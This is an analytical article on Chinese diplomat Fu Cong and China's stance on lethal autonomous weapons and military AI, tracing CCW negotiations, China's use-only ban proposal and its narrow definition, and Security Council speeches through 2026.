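# Fu Cong on military AI and lethal autonomous weapons

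## Who Fu Cong is and where he speaks on weapons

Fu Cong is a Chinese diplomat who has represented China at the United Nations in New York since April 2024. He worked on arms control for much of his earlier career, and from 2018 to 2022 he headed the Foreign Ministry department that prepares China's arms control policy. He has spoken for China at several points in the international debate over military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), particularly lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). These are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. China's main positions are that states should ban the use of such weapons but remain free to develop them, that an arms race in military AI should be prevented, and that people must keep control of nuclear weapons.

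### Career

Fu joined the diplomatic service in 1987. According to the biography in the United Nations' *New Permanent Representative of China Presents Credentials*, he worked in the foreign ministry's arms control department from 1997 to 2004, rising from second secretary to deputy director-general. He then held several jobs outside arms control, including six years as an adviser at the World Health Organization. In 2014 he went to Geneva as deputy head of China's UN mission, mainly to work on disarmament, and from 2015 he was China's disarmament ambassador there. He held that post in April 2018, when China announced its support for a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them.

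His next job was Director-General of the Department of Arms Control in Beijing, and the official dates for it appear to conflict. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) announced that Li Song was replacing Fu as disarmament ambassador, and the state news agency Xinhua dates that announcement to 3 February 2019 in *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors* (2019). But *Chinese envoy calls for adherence to multilateralism* (2018), also from Xinhua, describes Fu as head of the arms control department when he spoke in New York on 11 October 2018. The ministry used the title for him that November in *China and Israel Hold a New Round of Consultation on Arms Control* (2018).

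The most likely explanation is that the paperwork lagged behind the move, since new ambassadors need a decision from the Standing Committee of China's legislature. Fu's predecessor in Beijing, Wang Qun, had taken up a new post in Vienna by 6 September 2018, according to the UN Information Service's *New Permanent Representative of China presents credentials* (2018). Li Song was in Geneva from 2018, according to his biography from the UN Information Service (2023). So Fu probably took over the department in the late summer or early autumn of 2018.

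According to the UN biography, his term ended in 2022, so he still ran the department when China published its main paper on military AI in December 2021. He became ambassador to the European Union in December 2022. He presented his credentials in New York on 16 April 2024, according to *New envoy reaffirms Beijing's support to UN* (Zhang, 2024).

### Where states discuss these weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with a short set of common provisions and separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A rule on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, which in practice means a proposal passes if none of them formally objects.

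Talks on LAWS there go back to 2013, when the members called for informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three rounds of these followed, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has continued the talks. Despite the name, its participants are mostly government delegates. More than eighty member states took part in 2018, according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), and the Red Cross, campaigners and universities also attended. The group cannot make law. Its most recent task, described in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, was to draft elements of an instrument without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. It completed that task, and a United Nations transcript records its chair telling delegates that the group had adopted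 its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

Ten weeks later, on 16 November 2026, the CCW's members opened their Seventh Review Conference, a large meeting held about every five years, and Russia held it up by blocking the adoption of the agenda. The dispute was procedural and concerned the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the end of the week the members had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Because any member can block a decision it dislikes, a government that declares its support for the CCW process may want a treaty or may be quite sure that none will come.

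In the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a majority can pass a resolution over any state's objection, but the resolution is not binding. The committee deals with disarmament and international security, and every UN member has a seat. In 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), the resolution called on the CCW's members to work towards completing their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation". The committee begins each autumn with a general debate, in which delegates may raise anything on the agenda. The United Nations' *Pointing at Epochal, Positive Shift on Korean Peninsula* summarises the debate on the morning of 11 October 2018, when speakers, including Fu, covered Korea, Iran, chemical weapons in Syria, landmines and outer space.

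China is one of five permanent members of the fifteen-member Security Council, each of which can veto its decisions. Those decisions can bind every UN member, but the Council can also hold a debate without making one. For example, in the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres spoke first, followed by two professors and then presidents and ministers, each from a prepared text. Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, and for a binding treaty "by next year". Fourteen months later, the CCW's members had still not agreed to start negotiating a treaty.

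### What "autonomous" and "human control" mean

A soldier with a rifle chooses the target and pulls the trigger. A ship's defensive gun such as the American Phalanx can, in its automatic mode, detect an incoming missile and fire at it by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. The Israeli Harpy, a small drone with an explosive charge, circles over an area after launch, searches for radar signals and dives on the source. Nobody has to watch it or approve the strike. The Harpy fits the short definition of LAWS given above, but a state that prefers a narrower definition could leave it out. Much of the debate in Geneva is about which weapons the definition should cover.

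Human control is the requirement that people, not machines, decide on the use of force. Here too the phrase covers a lot of ground. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts noted in 2018 that autonomy "is a spectrum" and that different functions of one weapon could be autonomous to different degrees. It also went through six stages at which people deal with a weapon:

- political direction before development
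- research and development
- testing and certification
- deployment, training and command
- use, including the chance to abort
- assessment afterwards

Governments that promise human control can mean different things by it, from an operator who can abort the mission to a general who approved it a week earlier.

The group affirmed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on using weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This is a weaker demand than human control, because an officer who launches a Harpy can be held responsible for what it hits without having picked the target.

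Delegations in 2018 disagreed widely about what to do next. Some wanted a binding treaty, some a political declaration, and some practical measures under existing law, while others thought existing law was already sufficient. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes a continuing division in the 2025 and 2026 talks between advocates of broad prohibitions and advocates of regulation through existing law. It also reports that a growing number of states are exploring a mixture in which some systems would be illegal and the rest regulated.

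Military AI is also a wider subject than LAWS. The ICRC's *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* lists cyber operations and information warfare as concerns, and counts the idea that AI might direct decisions on nuclear weapons among the most worrying. (Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control those decisions.) A Chinese statement about "military AI" may therefore have little to do with autonomous weapons.

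### Whose words they are

An ambassador's statements on disarmament follow government policy. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists developing policy and guiding China's missions abroad among the functions of its arms control department. Fu received the department's guidance in Geneva, was in charge of giving it as director-general from 2018 to 2022, and now receives it again in New York. His speeches as director-general are probably the best evidence of what he himself chose to stress, but they are also government texts. The published version of a speech on nuclear testing, Fu's *Statement by H.E. Mr. Fu Cong* (2019), carries the standard warning "Check against delivery", meaning that the prepared text may differ from what he said.

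It follows that a Chinese position is not automatically Fu's statement, and writers often merge his words with those of three colleagues:

| Date | Occasion | Who spoke for China | Fu's post at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2021 | China submits its paper on military AI to the CCW | Li Song, disarmament ambassador | Director-General of arms control |
| 18 July 2023 | Security Council's first meeting on AI | Zhang Jun, UN ambassador | Ambassador to the EU |
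| 24 September 2025 | Security Council's high-level meeting on AI | Ma Zhaoxu, vice foreign minister | UN ambassador |

The 2021 paper is the hardest case to label. Xinhua (2021) quotes Li Song presenting it in Geneva, and the ministry issued it in the name of the state, as the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Fu's department was responsible for such policy, so it is fair to call the paper a document from his time in office, but wrong to quote it as something he said. The 2023 case is simpler, because Fu was in Brussels. In 2025 he held the New York post, but the Security Council was meeting at a high level, so China sent the more senior Ma Zhaoxu, as the ministry recorded in *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

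The confusion is understandable, since these officials use the same stock phrases. Zhang Jun called AI a "double-edged sword" in 2023, according to CGTN's *China backs UN to build guiding principles for AI* (2023). Fu had used the same image for technology in general four years earlier. Repeated phrases reveal little about the speaker, but a change is more interesting because somebody in the ministry had to draft the new wording and somebody had to approve it. The change might still be a drafting accident or a concession to a particular audience, so one change is a reason to check the next few texts but doesn't yet prove a new policy.

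### The October 2019 speech

Fu's address to the First Committee on 11 October 2019, which the ministry published as *Statement by Ambassador FU Cong* (2019), is a good text to practise on because it is available in full and covers China's entire arms control agenda. *Chinese envoy warns of arms proliferation, heightened tensions* (Hong, 2019) confirms the date and Fu's post as head of the department.

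He began with the United States, whose delegate had criticised China the day before, and said the Chinese delegation was "appalled". Then he listed four dangers to international security. The first was American policy on nuclear weapons, outer space and cyberspace, the second was withdrawal from treaties, and the third was American pressure on Iran. The fourth was technology. He spent two sentences on it, saying that it could do both good and harm and that its military use raised "ethical and legal concerns". He did not mention artificial intelligence by name in the speech.

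The proposals that followed had a similar balance, with three paragraphs on nuclear disarmament and one sentence on LAWS. Fu regretted the American withdrawal from the INF Treaty, which had banned a class of land-based missiles, and opposed deploying such missiles in the Asia-Pacific. He told the United States to extend its remaining nuclear treaty with Russia and to cut its "gigantic nuclear arsenal", and he repeated China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In the sentence on LAWS, the last before his closing remarks, he said China supported "continued and in-depth discussions" within the CCW and expected the GGE to make progress from the guiding principles it had already agreed on.

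The single sentence suggests that in 2019 the head of Chinese arms control saw American nuclear, missile and space policy as a much more pressing problem than LAWS. It does not show that China was indifferent to LAWS. The American withdrawal was only two months old, so missiles were bound to crowd out other topics, and the First Committee holds separate debates on conventional weapons later in its session.

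Fu's wording on technology had changed by November 2020, when he told a European Union conference that technological development had complex and profound effects on strategic stability (Fu, 2020, *Statement by FU Cong*). Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to race for advantage. In 2019 he had used the term when discussing the damage done by American policy, and had linked technology more loosely to "global security". The 2020 statement made technology part of his argument about nuclear weapons. It also added humanitarian problems to the ethical and legal ones.

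The verbs in the 2019 speech may be more revealing than the number of sentences. Fu wanted states to "negotiate and conclude" a legally binding treaty on weapons in outer space at an early date, starting from a Chinese and Russian draft, but he asked for discussions on autonomous weapons. He had made the case for binding law himself as Geneva ambassador in 2018. In *Statement by Ambassador Fu Cong at the UNIDIR Space Security Conference*, he responded to the objection that a space treaty would face problems with definitions, scope and verification. He granted that a treaty takes longer than voluntary measures, but answered that these could only supplement one. The same three difficulties come up whenever states consider a treaty on LAWS, but in New York he did not extend his argument to such a treaty or mention the ban on use that China had proposed in Geneva eighteen months before.

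## A ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them

China made that proposal on 13 April 2018, the last day of a five-day GGE meeting. Its delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added China to its list of countries that wanted a ban. It also asked the delegation what the ban would cover and, after getting an answer, told the meeting the same day that China's call was "limited to use only".

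Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, later gave a fuller account in *Report on Activities* (2018), writing that the delegation supported a ban on using such weapons "but not development or production". A state that accepted this use-only ban could still design, build, train with and store fully autonomous weapons.

The proposal set China apart from the other big military powers. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all refused to negotiate any new law at that meeting, so China was the only permanent member of the Security Council among the 26 countries on the campaign's list. China also disagreed with the campaign, which wanted states to ban development and production as well as use.

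As disarmament ambassador, Fu probably led the delegation, but Kania and Wareham both attribute the announcement to the delegation without naming a speaker. Fu or a colleague may have read it out, and a more junior diplomat could easily have answered the campaigners' follow-up question. It is therefore safe to say only that China's delegation took this position while Fu was ambassador.

### Five characteristics

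China had submitted a position paper a few days earlier, explaining what it understood by LAWS. Kania quotes its five characteristics:

- **Lethality.** The weapon carries enough of a charge to kill.
- **Autonomy.** There is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the device".
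- **Indiscriminate effect.** It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

The scope of the definition depends on whether a weapon must have all five characteristics. Kania assumes that it must, since she concludes that a single failsafe would take a weapon out of the category. She has good reason to, because if four were enough, China's paper would count ordinary landmines as LAWS, which China can hardly have intended. A landmine is lethal, acts without human involvement once buried, usually has no off switch, and kills whoever steps on it, so the only characteristic it lacks is evolution.

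Here is how the definition applies to three weapons an army might want: a loitering munition (a circling attack drone like the Harpy) with an abort button, a drone that picks its own targets inside an area a commander has set, and a swarm of armed drones that learns in the field.

| Characteristic | Loitering munition with abort button | Drone choosing targets in a set area | Swarm that learns in the field |
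|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy throughout | Doubtful, if someone is watching | Arguable | Yes, if nobody supervises it |
| Impossible to terminate | No | Only without a recall command | Only without a shutdown command |
| Indiscriminate | No, if it seeks one kind of target | No, if it can tell targets apart | No, if it can tell targets apart |
| Evolution | No | No, if its software is fixed | Possibly |
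| LAWS under China's paper? | No | No | Almost certainly not |

The loitering munition clearly falls outside the ban because it has an abort button. Even without the button, it would fall outside the ban if it still attacked only radar transmitters and did not learn.

The drone is harder to assess. A person arguably controlled the task, since the commander chose the area, but nobody did if the task began when the drone started looking for targets. Enemy jamming also complicates termination, because a drone with a recall command can't be stopped if the signal doesn't reach it. Neither problem affects the classification, since a drone with fixed software doesn't evolve.

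Only the swarm comes close to meeting the definition. It may learn things its makers didn't expect, although a government could always claim to have expected them. But the manufacturer can take the swarm out of the definition by adding a shutdown command, which any sensible commander would want anyway.

Delegates discussed a comparable weapon at the April meeting. The Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair’s summary of the discussion* (2018) describes an underwater vessel, then under development, with sonar, torpedoes and a copy of the ship registry. It would identify ships by itself and hold its fire, or divert the torpedo, if a ship was civilian. Under China's paper it is not a LAWS, because it distinguishes civilian ships from military targets, though many people would call it an autonomous weapon.

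The indiscriminate-effect requirement also weakens the proposed ban because the law of war already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians. A weapon that killed "regardless of" its targets would be illegal to use with or without a new protocol.

The group did not adopt China's list as its definition in 2018. Delegates argued over whether a stop button or self-learning should count toward the definition, and the chair recorded a feeling that they could leave such questions for later. The Chinese military has its own, much broader term. Kania quotes a 2011 military dictionary that defines an "artificially intelligent weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The underwater vessel would fit that definition well.

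### Is it reasonable to ban only use?

A ban on use alone is consistent with the CCW, whose full title refers to prohibitions or restrictions "on the use of" certain weapons. The convention's best-known success, a 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, is close to what China proposed. It forbids states to use lasers designed to cause permanent blindness or to transfer them to anyone else, but it does not forbid developing or producing them. China cited this model in a December 2016 paper supporting "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS".

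The blinding-laser protocol has worked in that armies have not made a practice of blinding people with lasers. It had 111 parties by May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. But armies gave up very little, because a blinding laser has one narrow purpose and soldiers have other ways to achieve it. Autonomy is useful in almost any weapon, above all when an enemy is jamming the radio link to the operator, so a promise not to use it would be hardest to keep during a war.

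Another reason to ban only the use of autonomous weapons is to protect civilian research. The software that lets a drone recognise a tank is closely related to the software that lets a car recognise a pedestrian, so a broad ban on development could obstruct both. China warned in its 2018 paper against any "prejudged outcome which may impede the development of AI technology". The campaign told the April meeting that engineers and scientists in its coalition wanted a definition centred on selecting and attacking targets, so as not to disrupt civilian uses. The research argument therefore counts against a broad ban on development, but a ban on building finished weapons that select and attack targets could leave most civilian research alone.

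Verification is a more serious difficulty. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be the same aircraft with different software, and an inspector walking through a warehouse could not tell them apart. A state could also delete the software before the inspection and copy it back afterwards. Use happens in the open, with wreckage and witnesses, but the wreckage won't show whether an operator approved the strike. The difficulty of verification is therefore a good reason not to rely on warehouse inspections, but a much weaker reason to think a use-only ban would be enforceable.

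The main objection to a use-only ban is that states tend to use the weapons they have, as some did with chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and many parties reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although both had joined the protocol. States eventually concluded that they had to ban production and stockpiles as well, which they did in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The main armies in Europe did hold large stocks of gas during the Second World War without using them in battle, but fear of retaliation probably had more to do with that than the protocol did.

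An army that had built and tested a fully autonomous mode for a weapon could start using it simply by switching it on, and could deny having done so. A ban on use alone would, on balance, be better than no ban if it covered real weapons, but hardly any would meet the definition in China's 2018 paper.

### Strategic ambiguity

Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accused China of "strategic ambiguity" four days after the announcement. She said it was winning credit for supporting a ban while leaving itself free to build almost anything. She suggested that one aim might be to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose armed forces have to worry more about public opinion. She connected this with the Chinese military's idea of "legal warfare", which means using law to constrain an opponent.

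Her most striking evidence is that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement. This is rather weak evidence of ambiguity, because China had told the campaign that it did not want to ban development. The contest was therefore consistent with its stated position.

Kania's argument about the definition is stronger. She says a ban on weapons with all five characteristics could imply that all other weapons are legitimate, including ones that most people would call fully autonomous. She also noticed that China's papers did not match its speech. China supported a binding protocol in its 2016 paper and asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms" in its April 2018 paper, but its delegation then called for a protocol. The public documents don't show whether the inconsistency was deliberate,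 and it's also possible that officials cleared the April paper before somebody senior changed the position.

She did not expect China to send lethal autonomous weapons into battle. She thought the technology was too brittle and that Chinese commanders, who hesitate to trust even their own subordinates with much independence, would want assured control over their machines. If she was right, China was offering to give up something its army did not want, though the offer could still have been sincere.

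Chinese delegates to the GGE have told researchers that they do not regard the definition as narrow. They think technology is moving so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a fair answer to the charge that full autonomy is science fiction, and it looks stronger now than it did in 2018. But it answers only part of the criticism, because a government would still have little reason to build a weapon that it could not switch off and that attacked at random. The delegates' worry would justify a ban on weapons that nobody supervises, a much wider ban than the one their paper described.

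### From "desire to negotiate" to "when the conditions are mature"

In 2022, Fu's last year as head of the arms control department, China submitted another paper to the GGE that divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. It described the unacceptable ones with much the same five characteristics as before. The acceptable ones could be highly autonomous as long as people kept control of them and could suspend them at any time. Kania had inferred from the 2018 paper that China regarded a large class of autonomous weapons as legitimate, and China now made this explicit.

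By the time Fu reached New York, China was attaching a condition to its support for a treaty. In October 2024 its delegation told the First Committee that states needed to negotiate a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024). A year later the wording was "when the conditions are mature", and the delegation added that states should first seek consensus on working characterisations and on the scope of regulation. The ministry published that text as *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). Neither text names a speaker, so these are Chinese documents from Fu's time as UN ambassador and not his own words. (Fu himself had called in October 2024 for the prevention of "autonomous killing".)

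The 2018 announcement, as Kania and Wareham report it, came without such a condition. Other states had meanwhile become more impatient. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil told the GGE, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft elements were already a "sufficient basis for negotiations". China's statement the following month implied that they were not. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, supported "continuing" discussions and did not mention a binding instrument on LAWS. The paper is mostly about other weapons, so the omission is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that China wanted to move quickly.

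China's latest position came in October 2026, when Sun Xiaobo, who now runs the department Fu once headed, gave the First Committee four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. "Differentiated regulation" seems to derive from the 2022 distinction, since it implies stricter rules for some systems than for others. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) quotes Sun as saying that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control", but "relevant" leaves open which systems he meant.

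By then, one of China's conditions had nearly been met. The GGE adopted a report by consensus in September 2026, so China could have blocked it but did not. According to 日本時事新聞, the report characterises LAWS as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. This characterisation is far broader than the 2018 list because a weapon need not be unstoppable, indiscriminate or capable of learning. Both the drone and the swarm from the table would count. The report also includes a request that states make sure, where feasible, that they can deactivate their LAWS, which would make no sense if LAWS were by definition impossible to stop.

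The scope of regulation remained open. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit and had mostly restated general principles of existing law. China could therefore still say that conditions were not mature, and its next vote suggests that it held this view. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

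### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with several incompatible proposals before them. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a 2028 deadline. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

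China's stated policy does not fully match any of these. Unlike the United States, China wants a binding instrument eventually, but it was in no more of a hurry than the Americans.

The talks ran through the night of 20 November, and the drafts became steadily less ambitious. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter for the advocacy group Lex International, followed the changes. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that by two in the morning the text had shrunk to an agreement to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

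Under the decision, the GGE is to meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. The group must now write the instrument itself, not just elements of one, and recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

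The press coverage barely mentions China. Neither Løvold, who blames Russia and the United States, nor the ABC News report mentions it. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays two EU diplomats' list of other governments that resisted binding rules, which does not include China: the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Before the conference, the head of Stop Killer Robots said that only about a dozen states opposed a treaty. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that she named the United States, Israel and Russia.

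China most likely had no strong objection to negotiating a treaty but did not want to spend any effort on getting negotiations started. It had abstained only three weeks earlier on a resolution asking for much the same thing. Much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, and a government that would rather wait can keep quiet while another objects. The GGE meets again on 1 March 2027, and its recommendation on legal form will need China's consent as well as Russia's.

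## Preventing an AI arms race

Days after the Geneva conference ended, Fu told the Security Council that AI and unmanned systems could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts. He had been making versions of this argument there since October 2024. The argument extends well beyond LAWS to how a military AI race might start and which countries ought to prevent it.

Fu argues roughly that AI is changing how wars are fought, and that governments that disregard each other's security concerns misread each other's intentions and so arm themselves. He says the major powers owe the most restraint, presumably because they have the most advanced technology, and that countries make the danger worse when they put up technology barriers and form exclusive groups. He made these points in several speeches, and the one from December 2024 comes closest to including them all.

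### Five speeches to the Security Council

During a Council discussion of science and security on 21 October 2024, Fu said that military AI was "disrupting traditional forms of warfare". He cited the fighting in Gaza and Lebanon, where he blamed "AI-driven algorithms and remote manipulation" for civilian casualties. The ministry published the full text as *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2024).

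These examples fit his case poorly because neither was an autonomous weapon. In Gaza, the Israeli army used software to help list targets, and officers approved the strikes. In Lebanon, "remote manipulation" most likely meant the pagers that Israel had packed with explosives and set off a month earlier, which didn't need AI. The Gaza example suggests that an army can leave the final decision to people and still kill a great many civilians.

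Fu said AI must stay "under human control at all times", but the only arms race he warned of was a cyber one. He spent far more of the speech on technology barriers. He accused "individual countries" of using national security as an excuse to strangle foreign high-tech companies. He also mocked the American slogan "small yard and high fence", which means strict controls on a short list of technologies, and said the small yard had become a "large yard with Iron Curtain". He then said such "man-made divisions" would do more harm to international peace than the risks of the technology itself. This claim is surprising because he had blamed algorithms for deaths in Gaza a few minutes earlier. He offered little support for it beyond a warning by Guterres about a world split into two markets with two sets of rules.

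Fu first spoke to the Council about an arms race in AI itself on 19 December 2024, at a meeting chaired by the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), Fu cited the 2021 position paper and said that all countries, "in particular the major Powers", should be prudent in developing and using military AI. He said they should "sincerely respect the security concerns of other countries" to avoid misunderstandings, miscalculations and an arms race. Later in the speech he called China "a major AI Power", so what he asked of the major powers applies to China too.

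Guterres had told the same meeting that the AI arms race "creates fertile ground for misunderstanding, miscalculation and mistakes". This reverses the causation Fu described, and both are probably right, because states arm out of fear and frighten their rivals by doing so. Guterres also said that no country should "design, develop, deploy or use" military AI in ways that violate international law, and he repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Fu did not ask for any ban that day.

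Fu said that China "firmly opposes" small groups of countries making rules and imposing them on others. He named no countries, but Blinken had just told the Council that nearly 60 governments, too many to call a small group, had committed to American-backed guidelines for their armed forces. Fu himself praised an AI study group within BRICS, a club of emerging economies, though the study group does not restrict chip purchases.

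Fu spoke for China at a high-level meeting on AI that France called on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua, he asked countries to be cautious about developing and using military AI, to avoid strategic misjudgement and an arms race, and to ensure that humans always keep the power to make the final decision. He also opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, both of which the law of war already forbids.

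The other permanent members disagreed over limits on AI, according to Xinhua's report on the session. France's foreign minister said that AI should develop no faster than people can understand and control its risks, and urged states to write common rules at the UN. Britain's foreign secretary also argued for regulation. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, and Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide for itself how to keep humans in control.

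In a speech on 24 November 2026, Fu said that technology had greatly shortened the cycle from gathering information to acting on it, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. He said that the more urgent a situation became, the calmer the parties should stay, to leave room for diplomacy. His point about speed explains how states might blunder into war better than anything in his earlier speeches. His remedy is weaker, because armies want autonomous systems largely for their speed, and a government that pauses to think may fear that its enemy won't.

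Neither that report nor the shorter English one, Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), mentions LAWS or the Geneva conference. The omission is noticeable because Guterres said in the same debate that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). But Xinhua's reports are summaries and can omit pointed remarks. For example, Jiemian News' *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026) reports that Fu, in a September speech, accused unnamed great powers of seeking "digital hegemony". Xinhua's report of that speech omits the phrase. So Fu may have mentioned LAWS in November without Xinhua reporting it.

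He had come closer to the subject on 29 October, in a Council debate on security at sea. He listed "loss of control over autonomous systems" as a risk, according to Xinhua's *China calls for efforts to ensure emerging technologies better serve maritime security* (2026). He mentioned it alongside cyberattacks and data breaches, so he was probably not thinking mainly of weapons. China abstained the same day when the First Committee voted on the resolution calling for negotiations on LAWS.

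### Two Chinese papers on military AI

The position papers behind these speeches are a little more specific. When Li Song presented the 2021 paper in Geneva, he said great powers in particular "should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. He also said China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority". In the paper, China argued that regulating military AI would build trust between countries, maintain strategic stability, help prevent an arms race and ease humanitarian concerns. It covered subjects ranging from military policy and research to law, ethics and the control of risks.

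The argument predates the paper. In *中国裁军大使李松在日内瓦裁谈会9月8日全会上的发言*, Li (2020) told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, that some countries were turning new technologies into weapons to gain a military advantage. He said this would affect the strategic balance and create new risks of conflict. He also attacked "technology decoupling" and a "technology cold war". Fu was head of arms control at the time, so in New York he was repeating an argument from those years.

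Li proposed "preventive" arms control, in which scientists would assess the military prospects and risks of a new technology early, and states would then discuss and negotiate rules for its military use. This is probably the most useful idea in any of these texts, since rules are easier to agree on before armies depend on a weapon. Fu repeated part of it in December 2024, when he asked for "anticipatory assessment and control of risks", but he did not say that states should negotiate rules based on the results.

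China's fullest statement on military AI from Fu's time in New York is an April 2025 submission to the UN, which the ministry published as *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It is also the latest paper on the subject in the ministry's list of positions, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. Its closing proposals use the same three headings as Fu's December speech: clear guidelines, governance measures and international cooperation. The submission goes further than the speech by reviving the 2021 standard for restraint, under which states may strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities" but should not seek "absolute military advantage through AI". It also adds that humans are the "final subject of responsibility" for what weapons do.

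China did not propose any ban in the submission, including one on using LAWS. Fu spent much of his October speech attacking technology barriers, but in the submission China only asked others not to hinder "innovation and peaceful uses". If China really thought that such barriers threatened peace more than the technology did, this was an obvious place to say so. China may have wanted to be polite, since states were submitting their views to a common UN process. But Fu made the same complaint in the October 2026 debate about the sea, and it looks largely like a trade grievance that he raises whenever the Council discusses technology.

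### Restraint without limits on development

In an arms race, states develop and build weapons because their rivals are doing so. China's proposed ban covers only the use of LAWS, so every country could comply with it and still race to develop and build them. China also asks states to be prudent in development, but this is voluntary and nobody can verify it.

Suppose two governments would both prefer a world without autonomous drone swarms. Each knows that a swarm would give the other a large advantage, and neither can check what the other is developing. Each therefore has a reason to build one as insurance, and learning that the other is building one too confirms its fears. Asking them to respect each other's concerns doesn't remove that reason. A ban on use might weaken it slightly, because a weapon is worth less to a government that has promised not to use it, but only if each side trusts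 the other to keep that promise in a war.

In a lecture in Beijing in June 2026, Robin Geiss, head of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. This would be closer to a limit on the race itself. Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Geiss hoped the United States and China would take up the issue. He thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for the time being. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, said that China and the United States should lead the rule-making. His advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with Fu's statement in December 2024 that AI governance should not be "determined by a handful of countries".

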